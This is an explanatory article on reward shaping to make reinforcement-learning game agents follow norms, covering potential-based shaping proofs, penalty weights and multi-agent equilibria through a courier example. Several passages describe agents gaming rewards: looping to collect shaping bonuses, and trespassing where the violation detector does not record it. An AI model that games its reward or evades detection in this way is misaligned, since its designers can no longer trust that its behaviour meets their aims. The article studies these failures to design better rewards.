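# Reward shaping for norm compliance in cooperative game-playing agents

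## Game score, norms and the extra reward term

Reward shaping for norm compliance trains game-playing programs to follow rules of conduct that the game itself does not enforce. A program trained only on the game's points learns whatever raises them, including moves that human players would call unfair, harmful or rude. The designer therefore adds a second quantity to the points, usually a penalty for each broken norm, and trains the program on the total. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how autonomous systems can behave ethically, have relied heavily on this method. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) lists 22 papers that modify the reward to get ethical conduct and 8 that modify the program's rule for choosing actions.

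### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household robot that receives positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

The same terms apply to a game, such as one where couriers deliver parcels across a small town for a shared team score. Cutting through a garden on the way would save time, and the gate is open, but the norm is to stay out.

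The game's state at any moment includes where every courier stands, which parcels are waiting and how much time is left. The agent picks an action, such as a step north. The game then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which may be zero. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes this setup as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

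The agent tries to maximise the return, the total reward over an episode, in which later rewards usually count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 15 that arrives after 30 steps is worth about 11.1 at the start, and the same reward after 10 steps is worth about 13.6. So a courier that discounts future rewards has a reason to hurry even if the game gives no bonus for speed.

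Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After every step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The designer's wishes affect this update only through r, so the designer can add a norm by replacing r with a different number and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. This probably explains much of the method's appeal.

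### Why games, and what "cooperative" covers

These agents need a lot of practice, which games can easily provide. Simulated environments run faster than real time and reset to exactly the same starting point, as *OpenApps* (2025) notes, while training directly in the real world is often too expensive or unsafe. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gave researchers a common interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games. The software reads the score from the screen image and the console's memory and converts it into a reward, as *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes. No human grader is involved, so the signal is exact. In many games it is also dense, meaning that points arrive often enough to guide a beginner, though this varies a lot from game to game.

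However, the score is an exact measure only of points. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) warns that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while neglecting what human players regard as the main goal. Games can also award points for bad conduct. In expert game walkthroughs, 17.2% of the rewarded actions were immoral.

Research on cooperation covers both fully cooperative and mixed-motive games. In a fully cooperative game, as Du and colleagues define it, all agents receive one common reward. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. Mixed-motive games fall between the two. Each agent has its own reward, and the agents can gain from working together but also have something to compete over. The couriers' game is fully cooperative because they share a team score. It would become a mixed-motive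 game if each courier kept its own earnings.

A single team score does not identify which courier's action earned the points. Individual rewards are easier to learn from, but they can create social dilemmas, in which each agent does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

### Norms, and what they do to the score

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can pick up a community's unwritten rules, defines a norm as a public classification of conduct as permitted or forbidden. Observable sanctions uphold the norm, rather than physical barriers or the agent's own task. A locked gate would keep couriers out of a garden without any norm, but a norm matters when the gate is open and people object to anyone who walks through. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) similarly calls behaviour normative when a conventional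 pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite.

In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book on social norms, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri allows that a social norm may have no enforcement. On her account, people prefer to conform if they expect enough others to conform, and these expectations sustain the norm. This may well describe people better than an account centred on sanctions does, but a reinforcement learner starts with no expectations about others. It does respond to a drop in reward, so the sanction is the part of a norm that carries over most directly into training. The norm term is in effect a sanction that the designer administers.

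How much agents need the extra reward term depends on how the norm affects their score. Some norms raise it. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes a foraging game with berries in 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats it, every further berry yields 1 point instead of 4. Agents would score higher by avoiding that colour, but the delay makes the cause very hard to find. The researchers then introduced a taboo. Eating the poisonous berry marked the agent, and others could take 35 points from it by hitting it with a beam. Agents benefited from the taboo because avoiding the berry also raised their score, and the punishment could come long before the poison took effect.

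Other norms pick one of several equally good options. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided everyone does the same. Bicchieri treats such conventions as solutions to coordination games, in which people care more about matching one another than about which option they choose. If couriers meet in a narrow alley, a norm of passing on the left doesn't lower the team's score, so in principle even a tiny norm term is enough to make them choose the left.

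Other norms, such as the garden norm, lower the score of an agent that follows them. Vishwanath and colleagues found more examples in the literature, including a "vegan" Pac-Man whose player must not eat the ghosts, and a "public civility game" in which rubbish blocks the agent's way and the agent must make a detour to a bin instead of throwing the rubbish at others. For norms like these, the extra reward term has to outweigh what the game rewards the agent for doing.

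Following an arbitrary norm can still make it harder for an agent to score well. Köster and colleagues added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, which removed a source of points but helped the agents learn to punish and comply faster and more stably. The 50 norms in *NormGym* are arbitrary by design, yet in every test episode the shortest route to the goal breaks the norm.

Whether a norm lowers the score also depends on whose score is counted. Bicchieri's social norms often require people to act against narrow self-interest by sharing, reciprocating or being fair. A courier scored on its own earnings loses by helping a colleague, but if the couriers share a score, the same help may raise it. A norm that protects something outside the shared score, such as the gardener's flower beds, still lowers the team's score. Whether agents should follow a norm that lowers the score is a separate question.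 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that many norms are harmful or inefficient, such as those that discriminate against women and minorities, and a norm term would train an agent to follow these as readily as any others.

### The combined reward

In the courier game a delivery pays the team 15 points, and crossing the garden gains 5 more because of the time it saves. The street route therefore earns 15 and the garden route 20. An agent that learns from the score alone will learn to cross the garden. The usual remedy is to train it on a combined reward:

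combined reward = game score − λ × violations

The weight λ (lambda) is the number of points subtracted for each violation. With λ = 2, the garden route is worth 20 − 2 = 18, which is still more than the street route. With λ = 8, it is worth 12, which is less than the street route. Li and colleagues use the same form of reward, subtracting λ from the task reward whenever the agent incurs a sanction.

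Since λ is measured in points, its effect depends on the scale of the score, which can change. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reports that some agents keep only the sign of each reward, so that every reward becomes −1, 0 or 1. If a designer applied this step after adding the norm term, the agent could not distinguish a penalty of 6 from a penalty of 600 when each arrived on a step with no other points.

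Adding the two quantities also loses information. An agent that receives 12 cannot distinguish a garden delivery with a penalty of 8 from a delivery that broke no norm and had a reward of 12. Keeping the quantities separate avoids this. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes Neufeld's norm-guided agent, which receives the number of violations alongside the ordinary reward and learns one Q-function for each. After training, it can predict both the reward and the violations for every action. It still needs a way to choose when the two conflict, but it no longer has to convert violations into reward at a fixed rate.

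### Two jobs called shaping

"Reward shaping" originally had a narrower meaning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the classical setting, in which the agent trains on the task reward plus an auxiliary term, but only the task reward measures success. For example, a small bonus for each step towards the customer's door helps a novice courier find the door. Once trained, the courier should deliver just as it would have without the bonus, but after less practice.

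The garden penalty, by contrast, succeeds only if the finished agent behaves differently from one that learned from the score. The compliant courier earns 15 of the 20 available points, so it looks like a failure if judged on game score alone. *ROSARL* (2023) similarly distinguishes shaping, which speeds up learning of the same optimal policy, from its own penalties, which aim to minimise unwanted behaviour whatever the original reward favoured.

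An extra reward term can represent something people care about or only hint at good behavior, and confusing the two causes trouble. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a critique of reward functions for self-driving cars, helps distinguish them. Fuel cost and collisions both matter to people, so giving up some of one for the other can be an improvement overall. A penalty for changing lanes is only a hint about good driving, and a car that avoids lane changes too strictly may fail to move away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the 19 publications surveyed, 13 clearly included such hints. Eight of the 13 were among the papers examined most closely, and none of those eight explicitly separated the hints from the true objective. For the couriers, the designer has to decide whether staying out of the garden matters in itself or stands in for something else, such as intact flower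 beds. If it matters in itself, losing 5 points for it is an acceptable trade-off, not a defect of training.

In an early example, *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) used the name "shaping" for an added reward that changes the agent's goal. A simulated robot crossed a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk, earning 20 points for reaching it and losing 1 for each other step it took. The room also held sixteen babies, five of them crying, who had no effect on the task reward. The added term compared the robot's choices with a policy derived from human behaviour, penalising actions that humans almost never take and rewarding those they strongly favour. The "human" data were synthetic, generated by random walks that obeyed the ethical rules with probability 0.95. The robot learned to step on fewer quiet babies and comfort more crying ones,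 and the extra duties did not significantly slow its learning.

That is encouraging, but the room made compliance easier. It had 48,620 shortest routes to the milk, all 18 steps long and worth the same, and Wu and Lin expected some of them to satisfy both ethical aims. Much of the time, the agent may have needed the extra term only to choose among routes of equal value. The garden is harder because no street route matches the shortcut.

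### What the formula leaves open

A large enough λ gives the street route the higher total reward, but the agent still has to learn to take it. Li and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning, separately on each of their norms. Without penalties for violations and collisions, its task success was 100%. With both penalties, task success fell to 10.7%, and the agent finished the task without a violation in only 8.0% of test episodes. The experiment added or removed both penalties together, so the norm penalty may not be the only cause of the drop.

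It is also unclear who or what can specify the extra reward term, because its formula needs a count of violations and somebody has to decide what counts as one. For example, they would have to decide whether a courier breaks the norm if it walks along the edge of the lawn, or if another courier pushes it through the gate. Wu and Lin doubted that designers could list every ethically relevant situation in advance, and added that the right verdict may change with circumstances. Knowing the norm matters a great deal in practice. In *NormGym*, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task without a violation in 44.0% of episodes when it had to infer the norm from other agents' behaviour and sanctions, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm.

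With the extra term in place, training favours whichever way of lowering the violation count loses the fewest points. The agent can take the street, or it can cross where nothing records the violation. The second option keeps the 5 points and is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the written reward while failing at what the designer wanted.

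## Shaping rewards that leave the best strategy unchanged

An added reward can teach an agent the wrong behavior even when no norm is involved. The best-known case involves a simulated bicycle from the late 1990s. The mathematics that grew out of it identifies a kind of added reward that can never keep a courier out of the garden.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") (Randløv, 1998) describes how the agent first learned to balance. At every step it received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. The only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. On average the agent fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

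In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a bicycle while steering it to a particular place. To help, they added a bonus for each move in the goal's direction and deducted nothing for moves in the opposite one. Instead of reaching the goal, the agent kept circling its starting point in loops with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected reward on the part of each circle where it was heading towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

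*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a few states in a row. The agent loses 1 point for every step except the last, into the goal, which earns 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each earlier step toward the goal, so a step forward earns 3 − 1 = 2 points and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1 point and returns the agent to where it started. Without discounting, the agent can repeat this until it has collected more than any trip to the goal would earn.

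Discounting can make going straight to the goal worth more than stepping back and forth forever, but only if it is steep enough. With γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 51 points and the direct route about 103. With γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 501 and the direct route about 106. Similarly, a courier that earns a small bonus for each step towards the customer's door can collect bonuses by pacing up and down outside.

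Modern algorithms are vulnerable to this too. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid through the single opening in a wall or a line of lava. In 20 of the runs, the agent received a bonus whenever it reduced its straight-line distance to the goal, and lost nothing when it moved away. No agent learned the task in these runs. The trained agents went in loops in almost every test episode, although agents trained without a bonus had solved the wall version almost every time.

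### Paying for position

The obvious fix is to penalize steps in the wrong direction. In Klassen's row of states, a step back would lose the 3 points gained by the step forward. Going forward and back would then give a total reward of −2, the same as without shaping.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

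F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential works like height on a hillside. The agent gains points for climbing and loses them on the way down, so it can't increase its total by walking in circles. The γ is necessary because the agent discounts later rewards, and it must equal the discount factor the agent uses in learning.

They proved that this extra reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, whatever values the designer chooses for Φ.

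The proof takes only a few lines. Let Q\*(s, a) be the highest return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits this return into the next reward and the best that can follow:

Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

E stands for the average over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, the subtracted part can move inside the maximum:

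Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The middle terms are exactly F. Writing Q̂(s, a) for Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) gives

Q̂(s, a) = E[ r + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the game with the shaped reward. With γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q̂ must be the optimal Q-function of the shaped game. It differs from the original game's optimal Q-function by Φ(s), which depends only on the state. In any state, shaping therefore shifts the value of every action by the same amount, so the best action does not change.

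Klassen points out that the same shift applies to every policy, including bad ones. A policy that came within 2 points of the optimum before shaping still does afterwards.

The theorem permits any potential, but some help more than others. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, because every shaped value is then zero and the agent has very little left to learn. Designers rarely know these values, so they have to approximate them. In one of the test problems of Ng and colleagues, an agent crossing a grid lost 1 point per step. Each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another problem, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with the number of flags collected.

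### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. An added reward that does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) makes a worse policy optimal in at least one game, though not necessarily in every game. The designer can rule this out only by knowing something about the game. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the result by showing that, even with certain kinds of knowledge about how states follow one another, potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition.

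The converse still allows a reward that is not potential-based to leave the best policy unchanged in some games. The weak garden penalty of 2 per trespass (λ = 2) is not potential-based, yet the shortcut stayed optimal. If the shortcut had saved only 1 point, the same penalty would have changed the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, which includes more than potential-based changes.

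The theorem guarantees that adding a difference of potentials to the reward to speed up learning won't change the best strategy. This guarantee is a problem for someone who wants to enforce a norm, because a norm term that turns out to be a difference of potentials cannot make the street optimal if it wasn't already.

### How the garden penalty comes back

Suppose a designer likes the guarantee and tries to express the norm as a potential. The garden gets −10 and every other place 0, with γ = 0.99. A courier that steps into the garden receives

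0.99 × (−10) − 0 = −9.9

This looks like a deterrent, since the shortcut gains only 5 points. But when the courier steps out on the far side, it receives

0.99 × 0 − (−10) = +10

That reward comes one step later, so it is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 at the moment of entry. This cancels the courier's earlier loss, so the shortcut is worth as much as before and remains the best route.

Staying longer in the garden makes no difference. Each further step inside earns the courier 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 points, which exactly offsets the loss from having to wait longer to get back the 10 points on leaving. A larger potential doesn't help. With −1,000, the courier loses 990 points on entering and gains 1,000 a step later, which are worth 990 after discounting. The designer can raise a fixed penalty λ until the street is the better route, but no potential, however large, can have this effect.

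Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried something similar with lava. In one condition they lowered the potential of the cells next to it, which made no detectable difference to how well the agents learned. They point out that such a potential does not change the best policy or guarantee that the agent stays safe while learning.

The shaping also rewarded agents for stepping into the lava. That step ended the episode, where the potential had to be zero, while the potential elsewhere was negative and rose towards zero near the goal. Entering the lava therefore raised the potential. Halfway to the goal, with a potential based on straight-line distance, it brought a shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step forward. Over a whole episode this evens out, and dying is never the best policy. But in the first 500,000 training steps, 53.3% of episodes ended in the lava, compared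 with 22.5% for agents without shaping. Similarly, if a referee ended the game whenever a courier entered the garden, a potential that was negative everywhere else could reward the step it was meant to discourage.

### Why remembering the trespass does not help

The courier gets the penalty back by leaving the garden, so a designer might try to make the mark permanent. The game can add a note to the state, "this courier has trespassed", and assign a potential of −10 to every state with that note. The courier then loses 9.9 when it enters the garden and never returns to an unmarked state.

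Whether this works depends on what happens at the end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps. Each potential along the way appears twice, once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure, and the two cancel. Only the first and the last remain:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

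The agent can't influence the starting potential Φ(s₀), but its actions affect which state it ends in, so a non-zero Φ(s_N) is a real reward for ending there.

Grześ gives an example with two exits. The first pays 0 points and has a potential of 1,000, and the second pays 100 and has a potential of 10. Starting from a state with potential 0 and with γ = 0.99, an agent gets 990 for the first exit and 109.9 for the second. The potential has changed the best policy, which the theorem was supposed to rule out. To restore the guarantee, the potential must be zero wherever an episode stops, including states where the game runs out of time. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

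The marked courier's potential therefore rises from −10 to 0 on the last step, which gives it 10 points. After discounting, these points and the 0.1 points for each step in between fully offset the 9.9 points that the courier lost earlier. The loss would be offset even in a game without an end, because 0.1 points per step forever, discounted, add up to exactly 9.9.

The designer could leave the final potential at −10. In an episode of 30 steps, trespassing would then subtract 10 points at the end, equivalent to about 7.4 at the start after discounting, and this may well be enough to keep the courier on the street. But the theorem no longer covers such a term, which amounts to an ordinary penalty applied at the end of the episode.

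Implementations differ on what counts as the end of an episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cut episodes off after 324 steps but kept the usual potential there, because they did not consider running out of time a real end state. By then, discounting has reduced rewards to about 4% of their original value, so a potential of −10 would lower the total reward by only about 0.4 points.

### A potential is a first guess

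Potential-based shaping doesn't change which strategy is best, so it must work by changing how the agent learns that strategy. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learners. One receives the shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its initial estimate for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). If both go through the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts throughout.

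The proof is by induction. At the start, neither learner has changed its estimates. Suppose that their changes have been equal so far, and both now move from s to s′. The shaped learner's update contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as its extra reward. The other learner's update contains the same two terms because its initial estimates were higher by Φ(s′) for s′ and by Φ(s) for s. The updates are equal, so the total changes remain equal.

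In each state, the two sets of estimates differ by a constant that is the same for every action. The usual ways of choosing an action depend only on how the estimates compare with one another, so the two learners behave identically. This is true whether they always take the action with the highest estimate or do so most of the time and occasionally try a random one.

So a garden potential of −10 amounts to starting the courier's training with a low estimate of the garden's value. After its first visit, the courier will probably stay away for a while. If it keeps trying random actions, it will sometimes go through the gate, reach the customer early and correct its estimates. After enough of these trips, it will learn to take the shortcut.

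This could mislead a designer who stops training early. The courier keeps to the street and seems to have learned the norm, but it just hasn't yet learned the value of going through the garden. Further training would tend to remove this compliance. Pessimistic estimates can last a long time. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose initial values are too low may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem before it first finds a goal. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) also warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

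Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that changing the potential during training still leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the shaping reward uses the potential that each state had when the agent visited it. A designer could lower the garden's potential every week without ever making the street optimal. However, shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to setting the agent's initial estimates, because those estimates can't anticipate later changes.

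The guarantee also holds whether or not the potential is accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which obtains potentials from a model that interprets images and text, stresses this point. This is a drawback for enforcing norms, because even a model that recognised trespasses perfectly would have no lasting effect on the courier if its judgements were used as potentials.

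Potentials can still be useful alongside another kind of norm term. Once a fixed penalty has made the street the best route, the agent still has to find it, which is what Ng and colleagues designed shaping for. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, agents without shaping failed mostly because they did not find the opening. A potential based on the shortest path around the lava raised average final success from 76% to 93%. One based on straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, gave no detectable benefit.

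For the couriers, this suggests measuring distance along permitted streets. A straight-line potential would be highest near the customer's door regardless of what lay in between, and might draw a beginner straight to the garden gate. Even a good potential doesn't guarantee success. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar narrowed the agent's view in the task with the wall, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, while every run without shaping learned it. They could not identify the cause. Some designers also reward progress without using a potential, as in *NormGym*.

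### Several learners and the choice between equilibria

With several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so there is often no single best policy. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged, even if each agent has its own potential. They also proved the converse, in the same limited sense as for a single agent. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, independently proved the first result. The reason is much the same as for a single agent. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, shaping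 shifts the return of every policy the remaining agent could follow by the same amount, so a change of policy that wouldn't raise its return without shaping won't raise it with shaping.

The potential has to depend only on the state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) contrasts this with rewarding one agent for another's success. In the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Giving each player the sum of both rewards changes the game and makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium, a result that may be desirable.

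Shaping preserves the equilibria but can influence which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, worth 9 points, and a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks one of two actions. They get 10 points if their actions match and lose 10 if they don't. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risk and matching on either action. Taking the risk and failing to match is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better by playing safe.

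The researchers trained pairs of Q-learners for 100,000 episodes and repeated this 100 times in each condition:

| Added reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The best outcome, 10 points, in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours matching | The best outcome in 100% of cases |
| Potential that favours failing to match | The safe branch, with the best outcome in 0% of cases |
| Bonus for failing to match, not potential-based | Failing to match |

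The misleading potential made the agents miss the 10-point outcome, but it could not get them to do what it encouraged. They settled on the safe branch, an equilibrium of the original game, after about 10,000 episodes, compared with about 29,000 for agents without shaping. The bonus that was not potential-based had no such limit. It gave 30 points for arriving in the state where the agents had failed to match, which more than made up for the loss of 10, so they learned to fail to match.

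Grześ used the same game to show that the end of an episode matters here too. If play stops when the agents reach the mismatch state, and that state keeps a large positive potential, failing to match becomes a new equilibrium.

These results suggest that potentials could steer agents towards a norm early in learning. When two couriers meet in a narrow alley, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right. A potential that is slightly higher when couriers are on the left could tip their early learning towards that convention. It wouldn't make the left any better than the right, so nothing would pull the couriers back if they settled on the right, whereas a small fixed bonus for keeping left would pull them back. The designer also has to know which outcome to favour. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) notes that a shaping function fixed in advance may lead agents to a less desirable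 equilibrium, and proposes computing the added reward as the solution to an optimisation problem instead.

This method cannot enforce the garden norm. If all couriers keep to the street, any one of them can raise the team's score by 5 points by cutting through the garden, so universal compliance is not an equilibrium, and no potential can make it one. If the game already included a punishment that made trespassing unprofitable, as the taboo of Köster and colleagues did for eating a marked berry, staying out could be an equilibrium. A potential might then help the couriers find that equilibrium, but the norm would still be enforced by the punishment.

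### Keeping the score and the violations apart

The designer might try to avoid the problem by keeping the score and the violations separate, as Neufeld's norm-guided agent does. There is then usually no single best result, so researchers look for the Pareto front, the set of results that an agent cannot improve in one respect without doing worse in another. The couriers' front consists of 20 points with one violation and 15 points with none. A detour that earned 12 points without a violation would not be on it, because the street earns more, also without a violation.

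Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues (2017) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that potential-based shaping leaves the true Pareto front unchanged, for one agent or several. Shaping may help the couriers discover both routes sooner, but the shortcut stays on the front no matter how low the garden's potential is set. Somebody still has to decide that one trespass outweighs 5 points, and the agent needs that decision in a form that isn't cancelled when it leaves the garden by the other gate.

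## A fixed penalty for each violation

The simplest way to weigh points against trespasses is to subtract the same number of points, λ, every time a courier breaks the norm. The courier doesn't get these points back when it leaves the garden, as it would with a potential. The designer has to choose λ, however. If it is too small, the courier still scores more by taking the shortcut, and if it is too large, a courier early in training may never learn to deliver.

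### The smallest penalty that deters

The street route earns 15 points and the garden route 20, so a trespass gains 5. If the game recorded every trespass, any λ above 5 would be enough. Suppose, though, that the detector (the code that reports violations) notices only half of them. The courier then loses λ on half of its trips through the garden and nothing on the others. An agent that learns from returns ends up valuing the garden route at the average:

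20 − 0.5λ

This is below 15 only if λ is above 10. In general, if a violation gains g points and the detector notices it with probability p, the penalty deters when

pλ > g, or λ > g / p

If the detector detects one trespass in ten, λ must be above 50. If it detects none, no λ is large enough. An agent trained in the usual way responds only to the average penalty, whereas a person might stay out of the garden for fear of a heavy fine that is almost never imposed.

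The g in this formula has to be the largest gain that any violation offers. If the shortcut saves 12 points on deliveries to one remote house, λ must be above 24 to deter trespassing on those trips, even though anything above 10 is enough elsewhere. Delaying the penalty also raises the minimum. With γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives 30 steps after the trespass is discounted to about 74% of its value, so the minimum rises from 10 to about 13.5.

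False alarms also raise the required penalty, because they make the street less attractive. If the detector wrongly reports a trespass on a fraction q of street deliveries, the condition becomes λ > g / (p − q). With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, λ must exceed 12.5.

### The largest penalty a beginner can bear

These calculations compare couriers that already know their way around. A beginner chooses its steps more or less at random. Suppose it strays into the garden four times for every parcel it delivers, without saving any time. If the detector notices half of these trespasses, they cost 4 × 0.5 × λ = 2λ points per delivery, so the beginner earns

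15 − 2λ

A courier that stands still at the depot earns 0. For the beginner, going out is better than standing still only if λ is below 7.5. But λ has to be above 10 to make the shortcut unprofitable, so no constant meets both conditions. With λ = 12, the beginner loses 9 points on an average delivery, and standing still is the best thing it has tried. Taking the street would earn it 15 points, but it needs more practice to learn this.

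A better detector would not solve this. If a delivery is worth R points and the beginner trespasses n times on the way, λ has to satisfy

g / p < λ < R / (np)

Both limits contain p, so better detection lowers them by the same factor. Even if the detector detected every trespass, λ would have to be above 5 and below 3.75, which is impossible. Whatever the value of p, a suitable λ exists only if the beginner's number of trespasses, n, is smaller than R / g, which is 15 / 5 = 3 for the couriers.

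This is a reason to raise the weight gradually. With λ = 5, a beginner that strays four times keeps 5 of its 15 points, so it still gains by delivering. Trespasses that save no time lose points at any positive λ, so the courier can learn to avoid them. It will probably keep using the deliberate shortcut, which is worth 20 − 2.5 = 17.5. Once it rarely strays by accident, the designer can raise λ to 12. The shortcut is then worth 14 and the street 15, so the courier will switch if it still tries the street occasionally.

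The designer can also make the agent stray less early in training, for example by starting it close to the customer's door, showing it some good deliveries or using a potential that measures distance along permitted streets.

The lower limit follows from comparing the values of the finished policies, but the upper limit is only a rule of thumb about learning. A Q-learner that kept a separate estimate for every state and action, and never stopped trying all of them, would eventually find the street at any λ. This is because its update uses the value of the best available next action, even if the courier's actual next step is a mistake. But real training is finite, and a neural network shares its estimates between similar situations, so a series of early penalties can make it undervalue harmless steps near the garden as well.

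### Computing a sufficient weight

The courier game has only two routes worth comparing, but in a game with thousands of possible policies, the most tempting violation is harder to identify. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, showed how to compute a weight large enough to deter every violation. They knew of no earlier work that combined the rewards in a weighted sum and also proved that the agent would learn to comply.

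The agent receives a reward for its own task, penalties for breaking norms, and a reward for praiseworthy actions. A policy is called ethical if it has the smallest possible penalties and the largest possible praise. The agent should learn whichever ethical policy does best at the task. To achieve this, the penalties and the praise are multiplied by a weight w and added to the task reward.

They prove that a sufficient weight w exists by raising it step by step. Any unethical policy has a lower total of penalties and praise than an ethical one from at least one state. Raising w widens this gap until it exceeds whatever the unethical policy gains at the task. A finite game has a finite number of deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. One of the unethical policies therefore needs the largest w, and any weight above that rules out all of them.

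Checking every policy would take too long, so the algorithm computes only those that are best for some value of w. These policies form part of the convex hull. *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a workshop paper by the same researchers, showed that only two of them are needed to find the smallest sufficient weight, the most ethical and the second most ethical. The algorithm finds the w at which these two have equal value and sets the weight slightly above it.

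They tried this on the public civility game, in which rubbish blocks the agent's way. The agent earns 20 points for being at its goal and loses 1 for every other step. The ethical rewards are −10 for throwing the rubbish at another agent and +10 for pushing it into a bin. The algorithm found three policies, with these discounted returns:

| Policy | Task | Penalties | Praise | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
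| Throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Clears the way without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Puts the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The arithmetic for the first threshold is the same as in the garden. Throwing the rubbish gains 4.67 − 2.27 = 2.4 points, and a weight of 0.24 reduces the penalty of 10 to the same amount. The agent needs the higher weight of 0.7 only for the praiseworthy act of using the bin, because that loses it another 1.68 points.

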